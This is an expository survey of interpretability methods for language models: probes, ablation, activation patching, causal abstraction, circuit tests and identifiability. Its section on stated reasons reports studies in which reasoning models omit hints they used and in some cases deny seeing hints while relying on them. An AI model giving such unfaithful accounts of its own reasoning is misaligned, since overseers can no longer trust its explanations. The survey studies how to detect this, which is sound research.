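The added 1 stands for the real network. If training had no effect on the probe's accuracy, the real network would be equivalent to another random copy, and each of the B + 1 networks would be equally likely to score highest. With 20 copies, the real network would score highest by luck 1 time in 21, so p cannot be lower than 0.048. If even one copy does as well as the real network, p rises to 2/21, or 0.095. Twenty copies are also too few for testing many layers. A researcher who tests 12 layers and corrects for this by dividing the 0.05 limit by 12 needs at least 239 copies.

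The paper reports three experiments, each with 100 random copies. Probes for sentiment did far better than guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but they didn't do significantly better than probes on the random copies at any layer. Their advantage over the copies grew in the later layers, so a larger experiment might detect a difference. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the random copies only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain information about parts of speech, since much of it enters with the words themselves, as the paper points out.

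The remaining experiment used a small language model, Pythia-160m, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The copies kept the trained embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token as it enters the network) but had random weights everywhere else. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in the coordinates. This fell to about 38 per cent after the random layers, while the trained layers slightly improved on the embeddings and clearly beat the copies by the end. The model had therefore learned something about geography beyond what its embeddings contained.

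The choice of null model determines what a comparison can show. If the copies' embeddings had also been random, the comparison could not have shown whether the later layers added anything. Beating this kind of null model shows only that training made the information easier to read, not that the model uses it when answering a question about a place.

### The floor area in a physics problem

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, started with a cue that does have an effect, then looked for it inside the model. In one of their problems, the task is to calculate the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s, and the text also includes the laboratory's floor area. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly answered 36 joules whether the area was 10, 20, 40 or 80 square metres. But the probability it assigned to that answer with the largest floor was only about 36 per cent of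 the probability with the smallest.

The group wrote 155 such problems in four versions each, and used algebra software to prove that the changed detail could not affect the answer. They called a problem sensitive if the probability of the right answer fell by a factor of at least 1.65 between the original and one of the other versions. Qwen was sensitive on 70 of 140 problems and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 32, with 25 in common. The largest effects came from distractors close to the right answer, such as an irrelevant torque of 6.9 N·m when the answer was 6.928. By this measure the models rely on the irrelevant details, but that doesn't establish a shortcut, because a model may still answer correctly every time.

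Mishra and colleagues then trained a probe to predict whether a problem was sensitive, using Qwen's activations from before Qwen answered. They scored the probe by how often it ranked a random sensitive problem above a random stable one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Score |
|---|---|
| Classifier using only the words of the problem | 0.651 |
| Classifier using the model's uncertainty about its next token | 0.727 |
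| Probe trained to predict sensitivity | 0.760 |
| Probe trained to predict whether the answer will be correct | 0.766 |

The sensitivity probe did better than the words alone, but its lead over the uncertainty classifier could easily be due to chance, and a probe trained for a different purpose did just as well. The sensitivity probe may therefore mostly detect that a problem is hard or that the model is unsure. It still scored 0.738 after the group removed what the correctness probe could explain, so difficulty probably doesn't account for all of its performance. When the group left whole areas of physics out of the training data, the probe scored 0.750 on those areas, but this was statistically indistinguishable from the results with shuffled labels.

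A cue can also influence a model even if a particular probe can't detect it. A probe trained to detect which value of the irrelevant detail a problem contained scored 0.532, close to chance, although changing that value often changed the model's confidence.

The group also intervened in the network by removing the contribution of four attention heads in layer 16 on 20 strongly sensitive problems, all with a distractor in the same units as the answer. A score of 1 would mean that the distractor no longer lowered the model's confidence. The average score was 1.87, and nearly all of the effect came from one head. Random changes of the same size scored 0.02, and accuracy on 40 other problems hardly changed, so general damage to the network doesn't explain the result.

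This is better evidence about the mechanism than the probe provides, because removing the heads changed the behaviour. But 1.87 is too high if these heads only pass on the distractor's influence. With the heads removed, the model was typically more confident when the distractor was close to the answer than on the original problem. Inserting activations from stable problems that contained a distractor scored 0.59, so about a third of the effect is not specific to sensitivity. The same procedure had no reliable effect in Llama or in a third model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

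### Stated reasons

Asking a model why it gave an answer, or reading its chain of thought, reveals the reason only if the stated reasoning is faithful, meaning that it matches the process that produced the answer. Researchers usually test this by planting a hint that changes the answer and checking whether the model mentions it.

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, summarises two studies of this kind. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that a chain of thought can leave out a biasing feature that changed the answer. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models, which are trained to write out long reasoning before they answer, and found that the models mentioned the hints they had used in only a minority of cases. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes reasoning models that denied seeing any hints in the question while using them.

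The rates at which models acknowledge cues vary widely. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a cue 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without the reasoning training. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. A single figure for how often a model mentions hints therefore means little without a description of the hints. A model might also fail to mention a helpful hint because it solved the puzzle without using the hint, so an experimenter has to show that the hint affected the answer.

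Planted hints are artificial, but unfaithful reasoning also occurs without them. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) found it on standard benchmarks. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

One can also edit the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* describes earlier work on Claude models that cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, used such edits on small transformers that they had trained from scratch to do arithmetic in two steps. Results wrap around at 97, so −1 becomes 96. A typical line reads

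2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96.

If an experimenter replaces the written 18 with 30, a model that uses the written step should answer 11, while a model that works directly from the original problem should still answer 96. Wang and colleagues call the first stepwise reasoning and the second skip-step reasoning. Both give the same answer on an unedited line, so the written steps can be correct and consistent even if they don't influence the result.

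The group added errors to the training data. When few of the written steps contained errors, the models learned to use them, but beyond a certain error rate they began to ignore them. In one run, the group corrupted 1 per cent of the problems and 10 per cent of the written steps. The model first learned stepwise reasoning. Then, for a period, it spread its predictions almost evenly over all the numbers whenever the step contradicted the problem. Eventually it ignored the step. This makes sense as a way to reduce the training error, because the original problem was more reliable than the step.

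It is less obvious why models trained without errors used the written steps, since working from the original problem would have fitted the training data equally well. Wang and colleagues suggest that training favours the simpler rule, and using the written step takes one operation instead of two. As this explanation predicts, when they made the original problem longer, it took more errors in the steps before the models ignored them. But these were tiny models trained only to predict the next token, and large reasoning models, which also go through reinforcement learning, may not develop in the same way.

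If a model's reasoning leaves out a hint, that doesn't settle whether the model used it either. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A hint might also influence an explanation that never names it. The text would look the same if the hint had no influence, so reading more transcripts can't settle the question.

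### Looking for the cue behind an explanation

Eftekharizadeh tried to settle the question by looking inside the model. The experiment used 2,116 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a sentence in which a "domain expert" endorses one of the wrong options. Adding that sentence raised the rate of choosing the endorsed option by 68.3 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, 63.8 for Llama-3.2-3B and 65.0 for Qwen3-8B.

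The model then had to complete a sentence explaining why it had chosen that option. The explanations attributed the answer to the expert in 1.75, 0.43 and 6.43 per cent of cases respectively. Eftekharizadeh searched for mentions that the automatic count had missed and found only eight in 8,464 explanations. The 48-token limit had cut off seven of those just before they named the expert. Longer explanations might therefore mention the expert more often.

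The expert's opinion had clearly influenced the answers, but it was unclear whether it also influenced the computation that produced the explanation, even when the text didn't mention it. Eftekharizadeh tested three kinds of internal evidence that researchers often take as a sign of such influence. Each test included a control to check whether the result was related to which option the expert had named.

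Eftekharizadeh tested whether a few components of the network account for the effect on the explanation. On one set of questions, the most important components accounted for 2.42 times as much of the effect as a random set of similar components. But some components matter for producing any fluent text. On a separate set of questions, the ratio was 1.85, below the 2.0 required in advance, and the effect was also too small compared with its spread.

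Copying activations from the computation of the answer into that of the explanation changed the measured output by 0.194. Copying them from a run in which the expert named another option changed it by 0.189. If the activations had carried the expert's opinion across, these effects should have differed more. Nearly all the change therefore came from inserting activations from another computation, whatever the expert had said.

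The cue is easy to decode. From the activations during the explanation, Eftekharizadeh could reconstruct the difference between the expert naming one option and naming another, accounting for 94 to 97 per cent of the variation. This gave a direction in activation space that represented the change of option. If the explanation depended on that direction, erasing it should shift the explanation towards what it would have been if the expert had named the other option.

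The largest such shift, in Llama-3.2-3B, was 0.28 per cent as large as the shift from actually changing the expert's opinion. It was still reliably larger than the effect of erasing a random direction with similar statistical properties. Eftekharizadeh also scrambled the labels that recorded which option the expert had named, and fitted a new direction in the same way. Erasing this direction reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect. The rule set in advance required this share to be reliably below half, so the result failed.

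The scrambled labels are a demanding control because they preserve whatever the fitting method produces by itself. The edits were also about the same size in both cases, so a bigger edit doesn't explain the failure. But scrambling changes which pairs of options the method compares during fitting, so Eftekharizadeh describes it as a stress test that doesn't perfectly isolate the expert's choice. In Qwen3-1.7B, erasing the direction had no measurable effect. In Qwen3-8B, replacing the activations along it had a detectable effect, but it was only about 0.01% as large as the effect of changing the opinion.

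A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, met the standard on one measure. This test replaced the activations along the direction with those from a run in which the expert named another option, rather than erasing the direction. The effect was only 0.047 per cent as large as that of changing the opinion itself, but it was reliably larger than the effects of both controls. However, the replacement altered the activations about three times as much as the scrambled control did and about twelve times as much as the random one, which could by itself explain the larger effect. Eftekharizadeh reported this problem along with the pass and did not change the standard afterwards.

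The comparison also changes both the option the expert names and whether the expert agrees with the answer being explained, because that answer stays the same. Even a clear pass could not have shown which change mattered.

The results for Llama-3.2-1B also show that decodability is a poor guide to use. The expert's opinion was almost as easy to decode in this model as in Llama-3.2-3B, but it changed the 1B model's answers on only 29.7 per cent of the questions, less than half the figure for the 3B model.

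Eftekharizadeh concludes that the influence of the opinion on the explanations is "not established", but does not claim that it is absent. A search in a few places can't rule out that something in the computation uses the expert's opinion. The opinion might act through another direction, through components that the tests did not cover, or through a pattern that no single direction can capture. The sentence about the expert also remained in the text while the model wrote its explanation, so the model could still use that sentence even after an edit elsewhere.

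A claim is easier to refute if it specifies a route and a minimum effect size. For the activations copied between the two computations, the experiment's results are consistent with an effect specific to the expert's choice that is at most about 2 per cent as large as the effect of changing the opinion itself. This is evidence against any claim of a much larger effect by that route.

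## Tests that intervene inside the model

Erasing a decoded direction, as Eftekharizadeh did, is one way to intervene inside a model. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) distinguishes observation-based methods, which only examine a network, from intervention-based methods, which change part of it and measure the effect. Most interventions are forms of ablation or activation patching.

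### Removing a component or replacing its value

Ablation removes a component's contribution:

1. Run the model on a set of inputs and record its answers.
2. Run it on the same inputs again, but replace the component's activation with a value that doesn't depend on the input, such as zero or the component's average.
3. Compare the answers.

If performance drops when a component's output is replaced, the model may have relied on that component, or the replacement value itself may have disrupted the computation. If performance doesn't change, the model may not use the component, or other components may have compensated for its loss.

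Activation patching inserts a value from another input instead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with a model that knows where famous landmarks are:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activation of one component.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but insert the stored activation.
3. Check whether the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris".

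If patching a component's stored activation into the Colosseum run changes the answer, that activation was sufficient to change it in that run. The component may still depend on the rest of the network to name the city, and the model may not need the component, since patching a different one might work just as well. Some researchers count ablation as a kind of patching, but *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes reserving "patching" for activations taken from another input.

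A patch can also shift the probabilities without changing the answer. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, measure this shift as the indirect effect of a component a:

IE = m(original input, with a set to its value on the other input) − m(original input).

In the paper's example, the original input is "The teacher", the other input is "The teachers", and m is log P("are") − log P("is"). If the patch raised m from −3 to −1, the indirect effect would be 2, and the ratio of P("are") to P("is") would rise about sevenfold.

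### How much of the behaviour a circuit reproduces

To test a whole circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and see how much of the behaviour remains. Marks and colleagues define the faithfulness of a circuit C as

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)],

where m(C) is the average score when only the circuit works normally, m(M) is the full model's score, and m(∅) is the score when every component has its average value. If the full model scores 4.0, the fully ablated one 0.5 and the circuit 3.3, the faithfulness is 2.8/3.5, or 0.8. This tests sufficiency. To test necessity, one ablates the circuit and keeps the rest, which should bring the faithfulness close to 0.

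A faithfulness of 1 doesn't guarantee that the circuit and the model agree on any particular input. The formula uses averages, so a circuit that scores too high on half the inputs and too low on the other half can still reach 1.

Marks and colleagues looked for circuits that make verbs agree with their subjects in Pythia-70M, a small language model. They built the circuits from the features of sparse autoencoders, plus error terms for whatever the autoencoders failed to reproduce. Fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. They acknowledge that this comparison isn't entirely fair, because each error term stands for a whole pattern of activations. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that circuits made of neurons can be small too.

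The circuit that they explained in detail, for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", had 86 units. Their explanation is easy to follow. The model detects whether the subject is singular or plural, carries this information past the clause in between, and makes the matching verb form more likely. But the circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21, which means that by this measure its units reproduce only about a fifth of the behaviour.

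### Which published circuits passed

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) developed statistical tests for three properties a circuit should ideally have: it performs as well as the full model, contains everything critical to the task, and has no superfluous connections. They applied the tests to six published circuits. Two came from networks that a program called Tracr had compiled from written instructions, so the right circuit was known.

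| Circuit | Task | Performs like the full model | Contains everything critical | Nothing superfluous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Reverse a sequence; compute the share of one symbol | yes | yes | yes |
| Induction | Continue a repeated sequence, such as "Durs" with "ley" after an earlier "Dursley" | no | yes | yes |
| Docstring | Predict the next variable name in a program's documentation | no | no | unclear |
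| Indirect object | Complete "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" | no | no | no |
| Greater-than | Complete "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year | no | no | no |

To test performance, Shi and colleagues checked whether each circuit outscored the full model on roughly half of the inputs, with 40 to 60 per cent counting as a pass. The induction circuit outscored it on 3 per cent, the greater-than circuit on 7, the docstring circuit on 10 and the indirect-object circuit on 24. A circuit that is even very slightly worse every time fails this test, but one with large errors passes if they go in both directions equally often.

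If a circuit contains everything critical, removing it should leave a network whose scores are unrelated to the full model's. The test detected no relation for the induction circuit (p = 0.67). But the induction data include only 40 stretches of text, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often their test misses a real relation, so this result is weak evidence that the circuit is complete.

The test for superfluous connections added random paths to each circuit and measured the effect of removing a connection from one of those paths. Removing a genuine connection should have a larger effect than at least 90 per cent of these random removals. About half of the connections in the greater-than circuit and about a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit could be removed without making the circuit less faithful. The results for the docstring circuit are inconsistent. The main text lists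 it as passing, but an appendix reports that fewer than half of its connections stood out from the random ones.

The circuits still did far better than chance. Shi and colleagues compared each with 100 random circuits at each of several sizes. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's connections. The other two were more faithful than random circuits containing 30 per cent. The strict claim that a circuit does everything the model does on its task therefore failed for all four circuits that researchers had found in trained models, but the results were consistent with the weaker claim that these parts matter more than most.

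### Testing the procedure as well as the place

Even a perfectly faithful circuit is only a list of parts and connections, so someone who claims that the classifier checks word overlap also has to say what the parts compute. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, test such claims in three stages. First they write the claimed procedure as a small causal model, a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. Then they look for places in the network that might hold those variables. Finally they swap the value at one of these places between two inputs, which they call an interchange intervention, and compare the network's answer with the causal model's prediction.

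One example is a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The claim is that it first computes x + y at a place L, then adds z. The experimenter runs the network on (4, 5, 6), stores the activation at L, and inserts it while the network processes (1, 2, 3). If the claim is right, the network should output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If L held only x, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If L held the total of all three numbers, it would be 15, and if L had no effect, it would stay at 6. Without the swap, the network would output the same sums in all four cases, so ordinary inputs can't distinguish them.

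With single digits there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs, so a researcher could test every pair. If the predictions for L and for the place that holds z are right for every pair, the causal model is an abstraction of the network, meaning that each change to a variable in the model has a counterpart in the network with the same result.

Geiger and colleagues applied the method to classifiers trained on an artificial set of sentence pairs with many quantifiers and negations, such as "every baker eats no bread". The set's designers had computed the labels with a tree of steps that relates matching phrases in the two sentences and combines the results. BERT classified 88.5 per cent of the test pairs correctly, compared with 46.3 per cent for an LSTM, an older kind of network. The swaps showed that BERT partly followed the tree, while the LSTM showed no sign of it. According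 to *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), BERT partly represented the relation between phrases such as "stale bread" and "bread". This is evidence against the claim that BERT relied on word overlap alone, but BERT may still have used shortcuts on inputs where the tree's predictions about the swaps failed.

### Word overlap against entailment

The method can also compare two rival claims about version 2 of the company's classifier. Let the first sentence always be "The tall doctor paid the actor", and let the second sentence be one of four:

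- A: "The doctor paid the actor"
- B: "The actor paid the doctor"
- C: "The lawyer paid the actor"
- D: "The doctor paid the lawyer"

Both claimed procedures check the subject and the object of the second sentence separately, and answer "yes" if both checks succeed. The overlap procedure checks whether each noun occurs anywhere in the first sentence. The entailment procedure checks whether the subject is the person who paid and the object is the person who received the money.

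| Second sentence | Overlap: subject, object | Entailment: subject, object |
|---|---|---|
| A | pass, pass | pass, pass |
| B | pass, pass | fail, fail |
| C | fail, pass | fail, pass |
| D | pass, fail | pass, fail |

Suppose an experimenter has found a place in the network that may hold the result of the subject check. The experimenter records the activation there for one input and inserts it while the classifier processes a second input. Each procedure then predicts an answer from the inserted subject check and the second input's object check. The results in the last column are invented.

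| Input being processed | Subject check from | Overlap predicts | Entailment predicts | Classifier answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | yes | no | yes |
| A | C | no | no | no |
| B | A | yes | no | yes |
| C | B | yes | no | no |
| C | D | yes | yes | yes |
| D | A | no | no | no |

A procedure's interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which it predicts the network's answer. Here it is 5/6 (83 per cent) for overlap and 4/6 (67 per cent) for entailment.

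The entailment procedure's 67 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because the two procedures make the same prediction for three of the six swaps. On the other three, overlap is right twice and entailment once. The entailment procedure would also predict 83 per cent of the answers given by a null model that answered "no" to everything. Someone who reported only that figure could conclude that a classifier that ignores its input had worked out who paid whom.

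Both procedures predict "yes" for the swap from D into C, so this swap can't distinguish between them, but it is still informative. Without a swap, both would answer "no" to C and to D, so a classifier that copied its answer from one of the two inputs would output "no". A "yes" after the swap therefore suggests that the place holds one of two separate checks.

A real test needs many more swaps and a rejection rule chosen beforehand. A model using the entailment procedure might check the subject somewhere else in the network, so the experimenter should search for the best place for each procedure and then score both on new swaps. Even a score of 100 per cent shows only that the causal model is a faithful explanation under the interventions performed, as Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) put it in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*.

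### Causal scrubbing

Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed a related test, causal scrubbing, in 2022. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes it as testing hypotheses with resampling interventions that should preserve the behaviour. The experimenter replaces activations with ones from other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that the difference between the inputs is irrelevant. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform as well as before.

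Under the overlap procedure, the subject check gives the same result for A, B and D, so the experimenter may exchange their activations at that place. If replacing A's activation with B's changes the answer to A, the overlap procedure has left something out. Under the entailment procedure, the experimenter may not exchange the activations of A and B, but may exchange those of B and C.

Testing one place in this way is not enough, because a place that has no effect on the answer would always pass. The full method therefore also scrambles the parts of the network that should be irrelevant if the hypothesis is true. If the real computation happens in one of those parts, performance will drop.

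A vague hypothesis can pass easily. For example, the hypothesis that every activation depends on every detail of the input permits no exchanges, so it cannot fail. By Popper's standard it has very little content. A passing score is worth reporting only alongside how much scrambling the hypothesis allowed.

### Repairing a classifier by removing the cue

If a model relies on a shortcut, removing the cue from its computation should make it behave more as its designers intended. Marks and colleagues tested this with a classifier that reads short biographies and labels each person a professor or a nurse. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could do equally well using either profession or gender. They then evaluated it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

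The classifier used Pythia-70M's activations. Marks and colleagues found a circuit of 67 sparse autoencoder features that influenced its answers, and looked at the texts that activated each one. They judged 55 of the features irrelevant to the task, including some that promote words associated with women, and set all 55 to zero. They used no labelled examples that broke the correlation between gender and profession. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched each person's profession, the percentage that matched their gender, and the accuracy for the worst-performing of the four groups.

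| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The original classifier's answers on the balanced data already show that it relied mostly on gender. Removing the 55 features brought the match with gender down almost to the 50 per cent expected by chance, which is evidence that those features contributed to this reliance. General damage to the network can't easily explain the result, because the match with profession rose by 27 percentage points. The reliance on gender did not return after retraining on the original data, in which gender still predicted every label.

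The neurons in the fourth row had an advantage, because Marks and colleagues chose them using labelled balanced data. They had also planned to select neurons by inspection, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. The experiment supports a claim about the 55 features as a group, but it doesn't show that each one carries information about gender.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) tested a small model on a choice between two professions, and later results give reasons for caution about its tools. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues as evidence that sparse autoencoders often fail to generalise. It also cites studies in which circuits failed to generalise or changed with small choices in experimental design. A repair that works on one set of biographies therefore needs testing on biographies from another source.

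### When the replacement value is to blame

Each of these tests depends on assumptions besides the claim about the model, so the claim may still be true when a prediction fails. One assumption is that the replacement value removes the information in question and has no other effect.

Setting a component's activation to zero may disrupt later layers even if the component carries no information about the input. For example, if the activation always stays close to 5, later layers have adapted to that value. Replacing the activation with its average avoids this problem. Another option is to use the component's activation on a similar input, which is a value it actually takes, but this removes only the information that differs between the two inputs. In the greater-than task, researchers replace activations with those from the same sentence with "1901" in place of "1973". A component that only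 registers that the sentence contains a year would have much the same activation in both cases, so the test could not detect it.

Shi and colleagues found that the choice of replacement values can change the conclusion. When the values came from similar inputs, knocking out the indirect-object or greater-than circuit damaged faithfulness more than knocking out the whole model, but this did not happen with zeros. Replacing every activation gives the model's normal output on the similar input, whereas replacing only some mixes activations from two inputs and can produce an output that neither input would. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from knocking out a circuit is not enough to judge it.

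The control is to repeat the test with several kinds of replacement value, after stating which results would count against the claim. As with edits to the input, it also helps to compare the patch with one that should make no difference, such as one using a value from an input that differs only in an irrelevant way.

### When other components compensate

An attention head may supply a model's answer even if ablating it barely changes performance. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2023 study by McGrath and colleagues, who found that later components in language models can act as backups that are normally inactive and switch on when an earlier component is ablated.

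For example, a head may add 3 points to the model's preference for the right answer. When an experimenter ablates it, a backup adds 2.5 points, so the preference falls by only 0.5. To measure the head's own contribution, the experimenter can record the activations of later components in a normal run and hold them at those values during the ablation. The backup then cannot compensate, and the preference falls by the full 3 points.

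This control doesn't help if two components are always active and either is enough by itself. Ablating one of them changes nothing, even with the later components held fixed. The experimenter has to ablate both together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and therefore 10,296 pairs. Removing more components also does more general damage, so the experimenter should compare the result with that of removing the same number of randomly chosen components.

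### When a patch opens a dormant pathway

A patch can also seem to refute a true claim that some part of the network plays no role. Makelov and colleagues show how with a network that has three hidden units and simply copies its input. For an input x, the hidden units take the values (x, 0, x), and the output is

0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x.

Normally, h₃ alone determines the output. The unit h₁ carries the input but has no connection to the output, and h₂ could affect the output but is always zero. The experimenter runs the network on 5 and patches the hidden values into a run on 1, but only along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the normal output for an input of 5, although h₃ has not changed. The patch used the difference in h₁ between the two runs, which normally has no effect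 on the output, to make h₂ nonzero.

The same thing can happen in a language model. Earlier work had found that the MLP in layer 8 of GPT-2 small contributes little to the indirect-object task. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as intended. They trained one direction in that MLP and another in the residual stream (the running total of the layers' outputs) after layer 8. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. A value above 100 per cent means that the patched model prefers the wrong name on average.

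| What the experimenters patched | Layer-8 MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| All the activations there | −8% | 123.6% |
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The bottom row is their main control. Part of a direction may, like h₁, have no connection to anything later in the network. If removing that part eliminates most of the effect, the patch probably worked through a dormant pathway. Removing it eliminated most of the effect in the MLP but not in the residual stream.

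Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as facts about how networks represent information. They argue that the control can rule out a correct explanation. When they remove the disconnected part of the h₃ direction in the copying network, the patch changes the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. But the change is smaller because they leave the remaining direction shorter than before. Rescaling it to length 1, as a patch along a direction normally requires, brings the output back to 5. The rescaled control also gives 5 for the misleading direction, because only one direction in this network affects the output. The copying network is therefore too simple to show whether the control works. Their point about the MLP result is stronger. The patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they would read as a failure to find anything.

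A simpler control is to patch all the activations at the same place. In the MLP this had no effect in the intended direction, which was already a reason to doubt the 46.7 per cent. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, recommend this comparison for every trained direction. They prove that if you split an activation into perpendicular parts, then to a first approximation the effects of patching the parts add up to the effect of patching the whole. So a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output the opposite way. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained on film reviews had three times the effect of replacing the entire input, so the rest must have pushed the output the opposite way by about twice as much as replacing the input did.

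The excess comes largely from how the direction is trained. Distributed alignment search usually trains a direction to have as large an effect as possible. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared. This held across fourteen models for patches just before the output. By their standard, even the effect of the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful is inflated, since it removed 140.7 per cent of the preference, while patching everything removed 123.6 per cent.

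A flexible enough search may find the claimed procedure in a network that doesn't have it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work by Sutter and colleagues (2025) in which causal abstraction methods produced explanations even for networks with random weights. Anyone who reports a high interchange intervention accuracy after such a search should run the same search on copies of the network with random weights.

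## When several decision procedures fit the same evidence

Even when a network has learned its task, two incompatible accounts of how it performs that task may both fit the results of every test that researchers have run. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish as "El doctor perdió un estetoscopio". The English sentence doesn't reveal the doctor's gender, but Spanish grammar requires the model to choose one, and it uses the masculine "el". A critic might claim that it does so because the sentence is about a doctor.

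Suppose researchers find a neuron that makes the model write "el", and that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron is active for all these men and for nobody else, so it could stand for "doctor" or for "male". If it stands for "doctor", the model is choosing a gender based on profession, which is a bias. If it stands for "male", it only passes on the person's gender, and Lee and colleagues conclude that its role implies no bias. Ablating the neuron on sentences like those in the training data can't distinguish between the two readings, because "el" should become less likely under either one.

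Lee and colleagues recommend checking whether a reading still holds on sentences unlike the training data. Their example, "The doctor is the man", can't separate the two readings because it mentions both a doctor and a man. "The teacher is the man" and "The doctor is the woman" would. But even if the neuron turned out to stand for "male", the model could still be relying on a shortcut elsewhere. If the neuron is active for "The doctor lost a stethoscope", an earlier part of the network may have inferred "male" from the profession, or the model may default to the masculine, as Spanish does. If the model also writes "el" when a nurse loses the stethoscope, the default becomes the more likely explanation.

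Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the kind of data they are collecting could single out its value. If an experiment only reveals the sum a + b, no amount of data will identify a. Similarly, a decision procedure is identifiable if the kind of evidence allowed could single it out among the candidates. Collecting more sentences about male doctors won't help if the candidates all give the same answers on them.

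### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate explanation, to find out how many can pass the usual tests. One network learned XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR. One procedure checks whether at least one input is 1 (OR) and whether both are (AND), and outputs 1 if only the first check succeeds. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and outputs 1 if either check succeeds.

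| a, b | a OR b | a AND b | a without b | b without a | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both procedures give the right answer for every input, so only the intermediate steps could show which one the network uses.

The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues listed all its circuits, ran each one with the rest of the network removed, and kept those that made no errors. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate. A reading counted only if each gate's value, calculated from the gates before it, matched the value given by the neuron's activation. They found 85 error-free circuits with an average of about 536 readings each, or 45,543 explanations in total.

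They also searched in the other direction, starting from two candidate procedures and looking for groups of neurons that could hold the intermediate values. They accepted only matches with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent, and found 159, including some for each procedure.

The same neuron can have two interpretations. Suppose its activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.8 when only one is 1, and 1.5 when both are 1. The neuron computes OR if the researcher counts any activation above 0.5 as "on", but AND if the researcher uses a threshold of 1.

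This example also suggests that the totals exaggerate the disagreement. Both readings could be rough descriptions of a neuron that registers how many inputs are 1. The totals also count two circuits that differ by a single connection as separate explanations. Apart from the random noise that the group added, XOR has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. Still, procedures with different intermediate steps passed the tests, and researchers use the same kinds of test on larger networks.

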